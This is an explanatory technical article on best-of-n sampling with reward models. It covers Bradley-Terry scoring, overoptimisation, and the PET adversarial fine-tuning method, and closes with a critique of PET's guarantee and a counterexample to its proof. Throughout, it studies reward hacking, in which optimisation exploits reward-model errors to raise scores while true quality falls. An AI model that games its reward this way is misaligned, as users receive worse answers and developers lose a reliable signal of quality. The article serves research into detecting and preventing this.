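# Adversarial training of reward models for best-of-n sampling

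## Best-of-n sampling, reward models and reward hacking

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n candidate answers to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. This works as long as high scores go to good answers, but reward models make mistakes, and picking the top score out of many tends to select answers they overrate. Adversarial training tries to correct these mistakes by fine-tuning the reward model on such answers. Developers can collect them from the reward model's own best-of-n picks, as in the 2025 method PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), or find them with a separate search.

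### Learning scores from comparisons

Reward models learn from many thousands of comparisons. In each, a labeller reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, but labellers often rank several answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant for which labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, yielding 6 to 36 pairs.

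The reward model itself is usually a language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

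P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to lower the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen answer already leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 and training barely moves the scores. The loss rises to 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by two points, and training then raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

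The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. More importantly, the loss constrains scores only for the kinds of answers that labellers compared. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from its supervised policies, which had been trained only to imitate written demonstrations. For an answer unlike any in that data, the score depends on how the network extrapolates. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

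Some reward model errors are systematic, such as scoring summaries partly on length instead of quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether their reward models scored the improved versions higher. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the larger of their two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

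### Two uses of best-of-n

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. Best-of-n draws its candidate answers from a base policy. The method serves two purposes, and many papers call both "rejection sampling".

A system can run best-of-n each time a user sends a prompt, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires generating n answers for each one delivered. Alternatively, developers can run it over a large set of prompts and fine-tune the policy on the winners, so that a single answer from the new policy resembles a best-of-n pick from the old one. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), using it alone in the earlier rounds of training from human feedback and adding reinforcement learning later. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness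 of Best-of-n Sampling*, trained on the worst candidates as well as the best.

When best-of-n sampling picks an answer that the reward model has overrated, it does more harm in fine-tuning than in answering a user's question. The user gets one bad reply, but fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the answer, so the policy then produces more answers like it on its own.

### One overrated candidate

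Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases, and the policy writes four candidates. The numbers here are invented.

| Candidate | True quality (0 to 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 9 | 1.2 |
| B: correct but vague | 6 | 0.5 |
| C: off the subject | 1 | −1.4 |
| D: long, tidy and confident, but blames the Earth's shadow | 2 | 1.9 |

The reward model ranks A, B and C correctly, but best-of-4 still returns D. A candidate picked at random would have been better on average, with an expected quality of 4.5. D is a failure case, an answer that the reward model scores above a better one. D scores 0.7 higher than A, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a predicted 67% of people would prefer D to A. Lowering D's score below 1.2 without changing the other scores is enough to make best-of-4 return A.

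Answers like D may be rare, which offers real protection when n is small, but the protection weakens as n grows. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer, assuming no two answers tie. It is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that one draw from the base policy scores no higher than that answer, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If the base policy writes an overrated answer once in a hundred draws and nothing outscores it, F is 1 and G is 0.99, which gives the middle column below. The right-hand column adds an excellent answer that appears once in a thousand draws and scores higher than the overrated one.

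| n | Overrated answer picked, nothing scores higher | Overrated answer picked, a 1-in-1,000 answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 15% | 15% |
| 64 | 47% | 45% |
| 128 | 72% | 64% |
| 512 | 99% | 60% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 2% |

So a larger n favours whatever sits at the very top of the scores, good or bad. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked this out for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest among the wrong ones. For small n the average scores decide that contest, and for large n the spread does. If both groups of scores follow bell curves, and the correct answers have the higher average but the wrong ones the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The wrong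 answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the averages are one point apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. Modest changes to a reward model can therefore move the turning point a long way, perhaps beyond any n that a developer would use. The risky pattern is also common. When Yano and colleagues scored large pools of answers with well-regarded public reward models, correct answers had the higher average, but wrong answers often had the wider spread.

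### Distance from the base policy

Raising n moves the returned answers further from what the base policy would normally write. Researchers usually measure this drift with the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For best-of-n sampling, this is the average, over the returned answers, of the logarithm of an answer's probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the base policy. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

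For best-of-n the calculation is short. When answers are long enough that the same one almost never comes up twice, selection multiplies an answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. At n = 16 the top-scoring answer becomes 16 times likelier, while a middling one becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the picks gives

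KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.8 nats at n = 16, 3.2 at n = 64, 3.9 at n = 128 and 5.2 at n = 512. Each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats at most. The reward model appears nowhere in the formula, so the figure measures how hard one selects and is silent on whether the selection does any good.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. With only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when every answer is improbable and n is not too large, conditions that generally hold for long free-form replies but not for yes-or-no questions.

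Reinforcement learning, the main alternative to best-of-n, has no number like n to cap the drift. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers likelier, over and over. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is a fixed reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began. Averaged over the policy's answers, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep its answers near those the reward model saw in training. One drawback is that it penalizes an unusual good answer as much as an equally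 unusual bad one.

### Reward hacking and robustness

The score from an ordinarily trained reward model is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality one cares about. Reward hacking means exploiting errors in the reward model to raise the proxy reward while true quality falls. Older papers mostly call this "overoptimization". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

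*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking for methods like best-of-n by a threshold. Hacking occurs if, beyond some setting, such as a value of n, true reward is lower even though proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. Proxy reward alone is not enough to detect this, because if the same reward model were the judge, a best-of-64 pick would beat a fresh draw from the base policy about 64 times in 65, however bad the picks were.

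Reward hacking is different from plain overestimation. The winning candidate's score usually exceeds its true quality, much as the winning bid at an auction tends to exceed what the item is worth, but this alone is harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that if true quality is normally distributed and the reward model's error is independent normal noise, true quality still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly. They attributed actual declines in true quality mostly to selecting answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the reward model would then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

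A reward model is robust to reward hacking if true quality does not fall as selection or training optimises harder against it. Testing this requires measuring true quality at several levels of optimisation pressure. Suppose two reward models are tested at n = 1, 16, 64 and 512, and true quality is 5.0, 6.0, 6.4 and 6.5 with the first, and 5.0, 6.8, 7.0 and 5.5 with the second. Someone who tested only at n = 64 would choose the second, which is the right choice for use at n = 64, but only the first is robust over this range. Robustness alone does not make a reward model useful, since one that scored at random would keep true quality flat at every n without improving it.

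### Measuring the curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already plotted an early version of this curve using human judges. They trained summarisation policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, and labellers liked the summaries better at first and then worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. Human labels are too expensive for plotting many such curves, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and measured the "gold" score from the large model.

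The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it fitted

gold score = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

The α term describes the early gain in gold score and the β term describes the loss that eventually outweighs it, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores with less decline. In reinforcement learning, changing the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. The penalty acted like early stopping, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so the same KL distance does not mean the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

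The gold model is still a reward model, so this design would not reveal errors that it shares with its proxies. A later paper, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), instead measured accuracy on mathematics problems and found that it rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and n up to 8,192, and varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows this exact form.

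Their theory suggests that this is because the possible gain depends on the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the KL divergence is the larger of the two, selecting harder brings no further gain. But the result assumes that whoever picks the pairs for labelling has no information about how good the answers are. Adversarial training picks answers by their scores, so its gain need not grow as slowly with the number of comparisons.

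## How a reward model is trained against its own best-of-n picks

PET takes a reward model trained in the ordinary way and fine-tunes it against the answers that win its own best-of-n selection. Its developers first described the method in May 2025. A later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference the same year. Keeping n small or adding a KL penalty limits how far selection or training can exploit a reward model's errors, but doesn't correct them. PET tries to remove the errors without collecting new human labels.

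### The objective

PET keeps the base policy π₀, the number of candidates n and the reference policy π_ref fixed, and changes only the reward model r. Let V_r(π) be the average score that r gives to a policy's answers, over the prompts in the preference dataset, and let L(r) be the average Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled pairs. PET looks for the reward model that solves

min over r, max over π: V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + β L(r).

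Here π ranges only over best-of-n policies. Each policy draws n candidates from π₀ and selects one using some reward model, which need not be r. The weight β sets how much the labelled pairs count, so a larger β means less pessimism. It is unrelated to the β that weights a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

For any r, the maximisation finds the best-of-n policy whose answers r scores highest. The minimisation then looks for an r that gives even that policy only a small lead over the reference policy, while still predicting the labellers' choices well. If two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, but one gives its best-of-n picks an average lead of 3 points over the reference answers and the other a lead of 1 point, PET's objective favours the model with the 1-point lead. No reward model that fits the data at least as well as the exact solution can give its own picks a smaller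 lead, because it would then have a lower objective value and would itself be the solution.

The objective includes the reference policy's score because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Without that term, training could lower the objective forever by subtracting an ever larger constant from every score. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) subtracted a baseline policy's score from a similar objective for the same reason in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*.

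### From two optimisations to one

The best-of-n policy that a reward model r scores highest is the one that selects with r itself. This makes it unnecessary to search through all best-of-n policies for every possible reward model, which would take far too much computation. The result is a proposition in the PET paper, and its proof is short.

If two best-of-n policies have the same π₀ and n, but one selects with r and the other with a different reward model s, both draw candidates from the same distribution. We can therefore compare them on the same batch a₁, …, aₙ. Selecting with r returns the candidate with the highest r-score in the batch, so the candidate selected with s can't have a higher one. Since this holds for every batch, selecting with r also gives an average r-score at least as high over batches and prompts.

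The proof doesn't require r to be accurate. In the example about the Moon's phases, the flawed reward model picks D, which it scores at 1.9, while a perfect judge would pick A, which the flawed model scores at 1.2. Choosing the answer that r scores highest exploits r's errors more than any other way of choosing one answer from a batch, which makes it a natural opponent to train against.

With the maximisation solved, only a minimisation over r remains:

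h(r) = E[ max( r(x, a₁), …, r(x, aₙ) ) ] − E[ r(x, a_ref) ] + β L(r).

E is the average over prompts and sampled answers, the candidates a₁ to aₙ come from π₀, and a_ref comes from π_ref. PET lowers the average score of the top-scoring candidate relative to that of the reference answer, as far as the labelled pairs allow.

Liu and colleagues also simplified the maximisation, using a KL penalty. They let π be almost any policy and subtracted the penalty from its score. The best policy then has a known formula, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r / penalty weight), where r is the answer's score. Solving that formula for r let them drop the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, with an extra loss that makes it imitate a baseline such as the labellers' chosen answers. PET keeps the reward model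 and needs no KL penalty, because restricting π to best-of-n policies already makes the maximisation easy.

Ideally, one would choose the policy first and then judge it by the least favourable reward model that still fits the data, but PET chooses the reward model first and then the policy in response. Whichever is chosen second has an advantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the two orders can lead to different policies. Liu and colleagues proved that both orders lead to the same policy for their own objective, under certain conditions (mainly a form of convexity) on the class of reward models. Their proof doesn't automatically extend to PET, because a mixture of two best-of-n policies is generally not a best-of-n policy, and because PET has no KL penalty to make the best policy unique.

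### Why the gradient can skip the selection step

PET minimises h(r) by gradient descent on the reward model's weights. This seems difficult because changing the weights changes both the scores and which of the 64 texts wins, and picking a winner is not a smooth operation that software can differentiate.

PET can treat each pick as a fixed piece of text and differentiate only its score, because the slope of the top score is the slope of the winner's own score. If a small change in the weights lowers D's score from 1.9 to 1.8, D still beats A at 1.2, and the top score also falls by 0.1. The winner changes only when two candidates tie, and switching between them at that point leaves the top score unchanged. The top score has no unique slope at an exact tie, but training can use either candidate's slope.

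PET's developers make the argument with the chain rule. Let f(r, π) be the full objective before the maximisation. Then

dh/dr = ∂f/∂r + (∂f/∂π) · (dπ/dr),

evaluated at the policy that selects with r. That policy already maximises f, so a small change in how it selects has no first-order effect on f, and the product drops out. Economists call this the envelope theorem.

This works only because the policy maximises the same quantity that PET differentiates. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses a setting where that condition fails. In iterative RLHF, the policy's answers feed back into later training of the reward model. The gradient of the policy's objective therefore has two parts. The usual part treats the reward model as fixed, and the other measures how the policy's current answers shift the reward model's future weights. Unlike the corresponding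 term in PET, this second part doesn't vanish, because the reward model minimises its own training loss, which differs from the policy's objective. Standard algorithms omit it, which the paper calls a core flaw in current training pipelines.

### One training iteration

Each iteration of PET goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch of prompts and a batch of labelled pairs from the preference dataset.
2. For each prompt, draw n candidates from the base policy, score them with the current reward model, and keep the one with the highest score.
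3. For each prompt, draw one answer from the reference policy.
4. Compute the loss, which is the picks' average score minus the reference answers' average score, plus β times the preference loss on the labelled pairs.
5. Update the reward model's weights with one gradient step, treating the picks as fixed text.

If the picks average 1.9, the reference answers average 0.4 and the preference loss is 0.6, then with β = 10 the total is 1.9 − 0.4 + 6.0 = 7.5. The gradient step pushes the picks' scores down and the reference answers' scores up. In each labelled pair, it also pushes up the score of the answer the labeller chose relative to the other. The next iteration selects with the updated reward model, so the picks change as the model does. Most of the computation goes into generating n answers per prompt. Since the base policy never changes, developers could in principle generate the candidates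 once and rescore them at each iteration.

In the May 2025 experiments, all the policies and reward models were versions of Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with 1 billion parameters. The main task was to summarise Reddit posts.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt (n) | 64 |
| Weight on the preference loss (β) | 10 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Batch size | 128 |
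| Passes through the data | 1 |
| Sampling temperature, base policy | 0.7 |
| Sampling temperature, reference policy | 0.1 |

The base policy and the reference policy were the same supervised fine-tuned model, sampled at two temperatures. A lower temperature makes sampling less random. At 0.1, the model nearly always writes its most likely next word, while at 0.7 its summaries vary enough to give best-of-n different candidates to choose from. In effect, PET compared the highest-scoring of 64 varied summaries with one predictable summary.

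The learning rate was a hundredth of the team's learning rate for reinforcement learning. AdamW, the optimisation algorithm, typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. One pass through the data therefore leaves the reward model close to where it started, and training may stop well before h(r) reaches its minimum. The minimum shows the direction in which PET pushes the reward model, but it may not describe the trained model.

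PET's developers chose n = 64 because of limited computing power, though they also tried 16, 32 and 128. The choice matters because PET lowers only the scores of answers that win. An answer that the base policy writes once in a thousand draws appears in about 6% of batches of 64, but in about 40% of batches of 512. A reward model fine-tuned at n = 64 therefore gets little direct training on the rare answers that win at n = 512. It can handle them only if what it learned from more common mistakes carries over.

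### Where the labelled pairs stop the fall

How far PET lowers a pick's score depends on the labelled pairs. Take β = 10, and suppose that a prompt has one labelled pair, in which the pick is the chosen answer and the reference answer is the rejected one. Let m be the pick's lead over the reference answer. Treating m as free to move on its own, this prompt contributes

m − 10 log σ(m)

to the objective. As the lead grows, the first term adds to this total at a rate of 1 per point, while the falling preference loss takes off 10σ(−m) per point. The two effects balance when 10σ(−m) = 1. This gives σ(−m) = 0.1 and m = ln 9, or about 2.2 points, at which the reward model predicts a 90% chance that people prefer the pick.

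Increasing the lead from 4 points to 5 would add 1 to the total but reduce the weighted preference loss by only 0.11, so PET shrinks the lead. Increasing it from 1 point to 2 would also add 1 but reduce the weighted preference loss by 1.9, so PET widens it. Ordinary training on this pair alone would widen the lead indefinitely, because the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the lead increases.

Real labellers often disagree with one another. If a share p of many labels favours the pick over the reference answer, the balance moves to

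σ(m) = p − 1/β.

With β = 10, PET takes ten percentage points off the preference that the reward model would otherwise predict.

| Labels favouring the pick | Predicted preference, ordinary training | Predicted preference, PET with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | approaches 100% | 90% |
| 73% | 73% | 63% |
| 55% | 55% | 45% |

In the bottom row, PET ranks an answer that labellers slightly preferred below the reference answer. A smaller β would make such reversals more common. At β = 2, the pick only draws level with the reference answer even if every labeller prefers it, and at β = 1 or below its score falls even with unanimous labels.

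If no labelled pair contains the pick or anything like it, the preference loss doesn't oppose the drop in its score, which continues until another candidate overtakes it. In the Moon example, D falls from 1.9 until it is just below A's 1.2. Best-of-4 then returns A, and PET stops lowering D's score, even though that score still far overstates D's true quality. A's score stays near its balance point if labelled pairs support it. Otherwise, PET lowers it as well, and the scores of the top candidates bunch together.

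Taken to its limit, this bunching would make the reward model useless. If β were 0 and the candidates and reference answers came from the same distribution, the highest of n scores would exceed the reference score on average unless every answer to a prompt had the same score. The best solution would therefore be to score all answers alike, which turns best-of-n into a random draw from the base policy. The reward model therefore has to learn about quality entirely from the labelled pairs. The different temperatures in the experiments complicate this a little, because PET could lower its objective further by giving higher scores to the predictable summaries that the model writes at temperature 0.1.

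In practice, changing a neural network's score for one answer also changes its scores for others. Lowering the score of a long, padded summary tends to lower the scores of other long summaries, including some that labellers chose, and this raises the preference loss. PET can lower the scores of many picks without raising this loss much by reducing the reward for a feature that they share and that the labelled pairs don't support. Length seems to have been such a feature. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* reports that the ordinary reward model was biased towards long answers and that the fine-tuned one showed little of this bias. This is consistent with the ordinary model having overrated length, but PET would also lower the reward for length if longer answers really were better and the labelled pairs gave only weak evidence of it.

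PET's fine-tuned reward model had about as low a preference loss as the proxy it started from. The dataset's comparisons evidently allowed more than one way of scoring the answers they didn't cover, and PET relies on that freedom. A developer therefore could not have told the two models apart by checking how well they predicted human preferences on the dataset.

### Good answers that lose their score

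PET lowers the score of the best-of-n pick unless doing so would make the labelled pairs harder to predict. Nobody checks whether the pick was overrated, so PET also penalises good answers that are unusual.

Suppose the policy writes a fifth candidate, E, which explains the Moon's phases by asking the reader to carry a ball around a lamp. Its true quality is 10 and the reward model gives it 2.0, but the preference data contain nothing like it. PET lowers E's score just as it lowered D's. Once both are below 1.2, the system returns A, with a quality of 9. Losing E lowers quality by 1 point, whereas removing D raised it by 7, so PET would improve quality on balance even if answers like E were several times as common as answers like D. The advantage would shrink with a weaker fallback. If the best-supported candidate were B, with a quality of 6, losing E would lower quality by 4 points and removing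 D would raise it by the same amount.

PET in effect assumes that high-scoring answers without support in the data are more often overrated than excellent. This is reasonable when n is large, because picking the highest of many scores favours answers whose scores are too high. The assumption looks weaker when the base policy has improved since the data was labelled, because many of its best answers would then be unlike anything in the dataset.

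The KL penalty, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a last-resort hedge against a flawed proxy reward, has a similar weakness. PET's developers consider it too pessimistic because it excludes good policies merely for being far from the reference policy. PET has no term for this distance. It lowers an unusual answer's score only if that answer is selected or resembles answers that are.

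A more selective approach would measure how uncertain each score is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible scores and derive a cautious reward from it,

r_cautious = −b log E[ exp(−r/b) ],

where b is the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. If two equally plausible reward models give an answer scores of 2 and 0, the average is 1, but with b = 1 the cautious reward is 0.57. If both give it a score of 1, the cautious reward is 1. A very large b brings the result close to the average, and a very small one brings it close to the lowest score.

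PET itself produces a single score with no estimate of uncertainty, so selecting an answer takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. Its objective still partly accounts for whether the reward models that fit the comparisons agree about an answer. If they all give it a high score, PET can't lower that score without increasing the preference loss, but if some give it a low score, PET can move towards one of those models.

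### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

PET adapts an idea from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try new ones. Many such systems train a critic, a model that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. The critic makes its worst errors on actions that rarely appear in the record, and a policy trained to maximise the critic's estimates drifts towards actions the critic overrates.

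Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, countered this by lowering the critic's estimates for actions that a value-maximising policy would choose and raising them for recorded actions. As in PET, they minimised over the critic while maximising over the policy. They replaced the preference loss with the Bellman error, which is the difference between an action's estimated value and the reward that followed plus the estimated value of what came next.

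The objective in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is even closer to PET's. The critic minimises the current policy's score minus the score of the behaviour policy (the policy that produced the recorded data), plus β times the Bellman error. Replacing the behaviour policy with the reference policy, and the Bellman error with the preference loss, gives PET's expression.

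The order of moves is different, though. Cheng and colleagues choose the policy first and let the critic respond with the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. They approximate this by giving the critic a learning rate 1,000 times the policy's. In PET, the policy responds to the reward model, and does so instantly because best-of-n needs no training.

Cheng and colleagues proved that under idealised conditions, including a critic flexible enough to represent the true values, their policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0, the recorded rewards don't affect the critic, and the method just imitates the behaviour policy. Similarly, PET without labelled pairs would just draw at random from the base policy.

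## What the theorems guarantee

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) supports PET with a theorem. It states that best-of-n selection with PET's fine-tuned reward model performs nearly as well as best-of-n selection with any other reward model, provided the preference data cover that alternative. The alternatives include selection with the true reward, which would make this a strong result, but the bound is too loose to be informative in most realistic settings, and the proof has a gap that only a further condition can close.

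Let V*(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and let π̂ be the best-of-n policy that selects with PET's reward model. The theorem states that for any covered rival π, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the preference data,

V*(π) − V*(π̂) ≤ (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √(6ℓ) / (4√N).

N is the number of labelled pairs, every score lies between −R and R, and C measures how poorly the data cover the rival. The term ℓ is log(K/δ), where K is the number of reward models needed to closely approximate every model in the class. Quadrupling N halves the bound.

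### The premises

The theorem assumes that the class of reward models contains the true reward, and that labellers choose between answers with the probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that reward. "True reward" here means the scores that generated the labels. If labellers reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the true reward is higher for the wrong answer, and returning it counts as success. The formula also rules out circular preferences, in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

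Each reward model r in the class has a ratio, which is the amount by which r understates the rival's true lead over the reference policy, divided by r's root-mean-square error on the score differences in the labelled pairs. C is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative. (The printed definition omits the square root, which the proof needs.) If some reward model in the class could get the score difference right in every labelled pair and still understate the rival's lead, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The data have to cover the rival's answers, but not bad answers.

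Even good data cover a best-of-n rival less well as n grows. Suppose each labelled pair contains one answer from the base policy and one from the reference policy. As in the KL calculation, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives C² ≤ n²/(2n − 1). This bound is 1 at n = 1, about 8 at n = 16 and about 32 at n = 64.

The theorem also assumes that training solves the minimax problem exactly, which PET's short training run probably didn't do. It compares PET only with other best-of-n policies that use the same base policy and the same n, so it doesn't cover policies trained by reinforcement learning or show that a reward model fine-tuned at n = 64 still works at n = 512.

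### The size of the bound

Take 100,000 labelled pairs, C = 1 and a log term of 10. The bound then depends only on R.

| R | Strongest preference a reward model can express | Largest possible gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 98% | 4 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 10 | 273 |

Setting R = 1 assumes that people would prefer a flawless answer to gibberish at most 88% of the time. Under that assumption the result looks useful, since a lead of 0.17 points corresponds to a predicted preference of only 54%. At R = 5, which allows for near-certain preferences, the bound is 27 times the largest gap possible between two policies, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 7.5 billion labelled pairs.

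The bound grows so fast because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. Increasing a lead from 9 points to 10 changes the predicted preference by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so labels carry almost no information about the difference. The factor (1 + e^R)² accounts for this. Liu and colleagues derived it for scores between 0 and R, which limit leads to R, but PET's scores allow leads of up to 2R. Applying their lemma unchanged would raise the bounds to 0.86 at R = 1 and 5.9 million at R = 5. The printed factor is still large enough, because the slope of the curve at a lead of 2R is 1/(2 + e^(2R) + e^(−2R)), which is never less than 1/(1 + e^R)². Using this exact slope improves the bounds a little, to 0.12 at R = 1 and 270 at R = 5.

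The other inputs are generous. With C² = 32, the limit given above for n = 64, the bound at R = 1 is 2.8, which is more than the largest possible gap. A log term of 10 allows for only about 220 distinguishable reward models at a 1% chance of failure. PET's reward model has a billion weights. If each weight could take only two values, the log term would be about 700 million and the bound about 1,400. This overstates the log term, because many combinations of weights produce nearly the same scores, but the true value is surely far above 10.

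The theorem also sets β, the weight on the preference loss, to about 282 at R = 1. The experiments used 10, which makes PET far more pessimistic. With β = 10, the same derivation gives a bound of 2.4, or 1.1 with the exact slope, on a quantity that cannot exceed 2. Even in the most favourable row of the table, the theorem offers little support for PET as its developers ran it.

### The gap in the proof

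The proof, which follows Liu and colleagues, starts from the fact that PET's policy can do worse than a rival only if PET's reward model r̂ underrates the rival or overrates PET's own picks. Coverage limits the underrating, because a reward model that badly underrates a covered rival must also be wrong about many labelled pairs, which the preference loss penalises. Overrating PET's own picks makes reward hacking possible, and the proof has to rule it out in another way.

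It does so by using the inequality

f(r̂, π̂) ≤ f(r*, π̂),

where f is PET's objective before the maximisation and r* is the true reward. In words, r̂ achieves at least as low an objective as r* against the policy π̂. But PET's definition of r̂ doesn't imply this. It makes r̂ minimise the maximum over policies, which gives only

f(r̂, π̂) ≤ f(r*, π*),

where π* is the best-of-n policy that selects with the true reward. Since π* earns more true reward than π̂, f(r*, π̂) may be far below f(r*, π*), and below f(r̂, π̂) too. Using the inequality that does hold makes the argument circular, because the gap between π* and π̂ then appears on both sides.

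The problem occurs in a small invented example with one prompt and a class of only two reward models, the true reward and r̂.

| Answer | True reward | Score under r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.99 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.991 |
| Reference | 0 | 0 |

The base policy generates the good and the bad answer equally often, so almost every batch of 64 contains both. The reference policy always generates the reference answer. All 100,000 labelled pairs compare the good answer with the reference answer, so the bad one never appears in the data.

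The true reward scores its own pick 1 above the reference answer, while r̂ scores its own pick 0.991 above it, which lowers PET's objective by 0.009. r̂ fits the labels slightly worse, but this adds back only about 0.003 at β = 282, so PET chooses r̂ and returns the bad answer every time. Chance variation in the labels would reverse this choice in only about 6% of datasets. The gap to the rival that returns the good answer is 2, the largest possible. Yet every premise of the theorem holds, with R = 1 and C = 1, and the theorem bounds the gap at 0.17 in all but one dataset in 10,000.

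The inequality does hold if the class of reward models is convex and the solution has no ties. Convexity means that any weighted average of two reward models' scores is also in the class. Without ties, a small change to r̂ leaves the selected answers the same, so near r̂ the maximum over policies has the same slope as the objective against π̂. If no small change can lower the maximum, none can lower the objective against π̂. Convexity extends this to large changes, including a switch to r*.

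Neither condition is safe to assume. Averaging the outputs of two neural networks doesn't generally give a function that one network of the same size can compute. PET also tends to produce ties, because it lowers the score of an unsupported winner until another candidate has the same score. If the example's class also included all weighted averages of the two reward models, PET would settle on an average that scores the good and bad answers equally, at about 0.99, and the result would depend on how the software breaks ties.

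Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the policy first. For a given policy, the least favourable reward model by definition gives an objective no higher than the true reward does, so the inequality holds. The guarantee also covers training that chooses the reward model first, because their KL penalty and convexity condition make the two orders equivalent. In the example with averages, the ideal cautious policy returns the bad answer about 0.2% of the time. A KL-penalised policy can match a proportion like that because its probabilities change smoothly with the scores, whereas best-of-n switches abruptly from one answer to the other.

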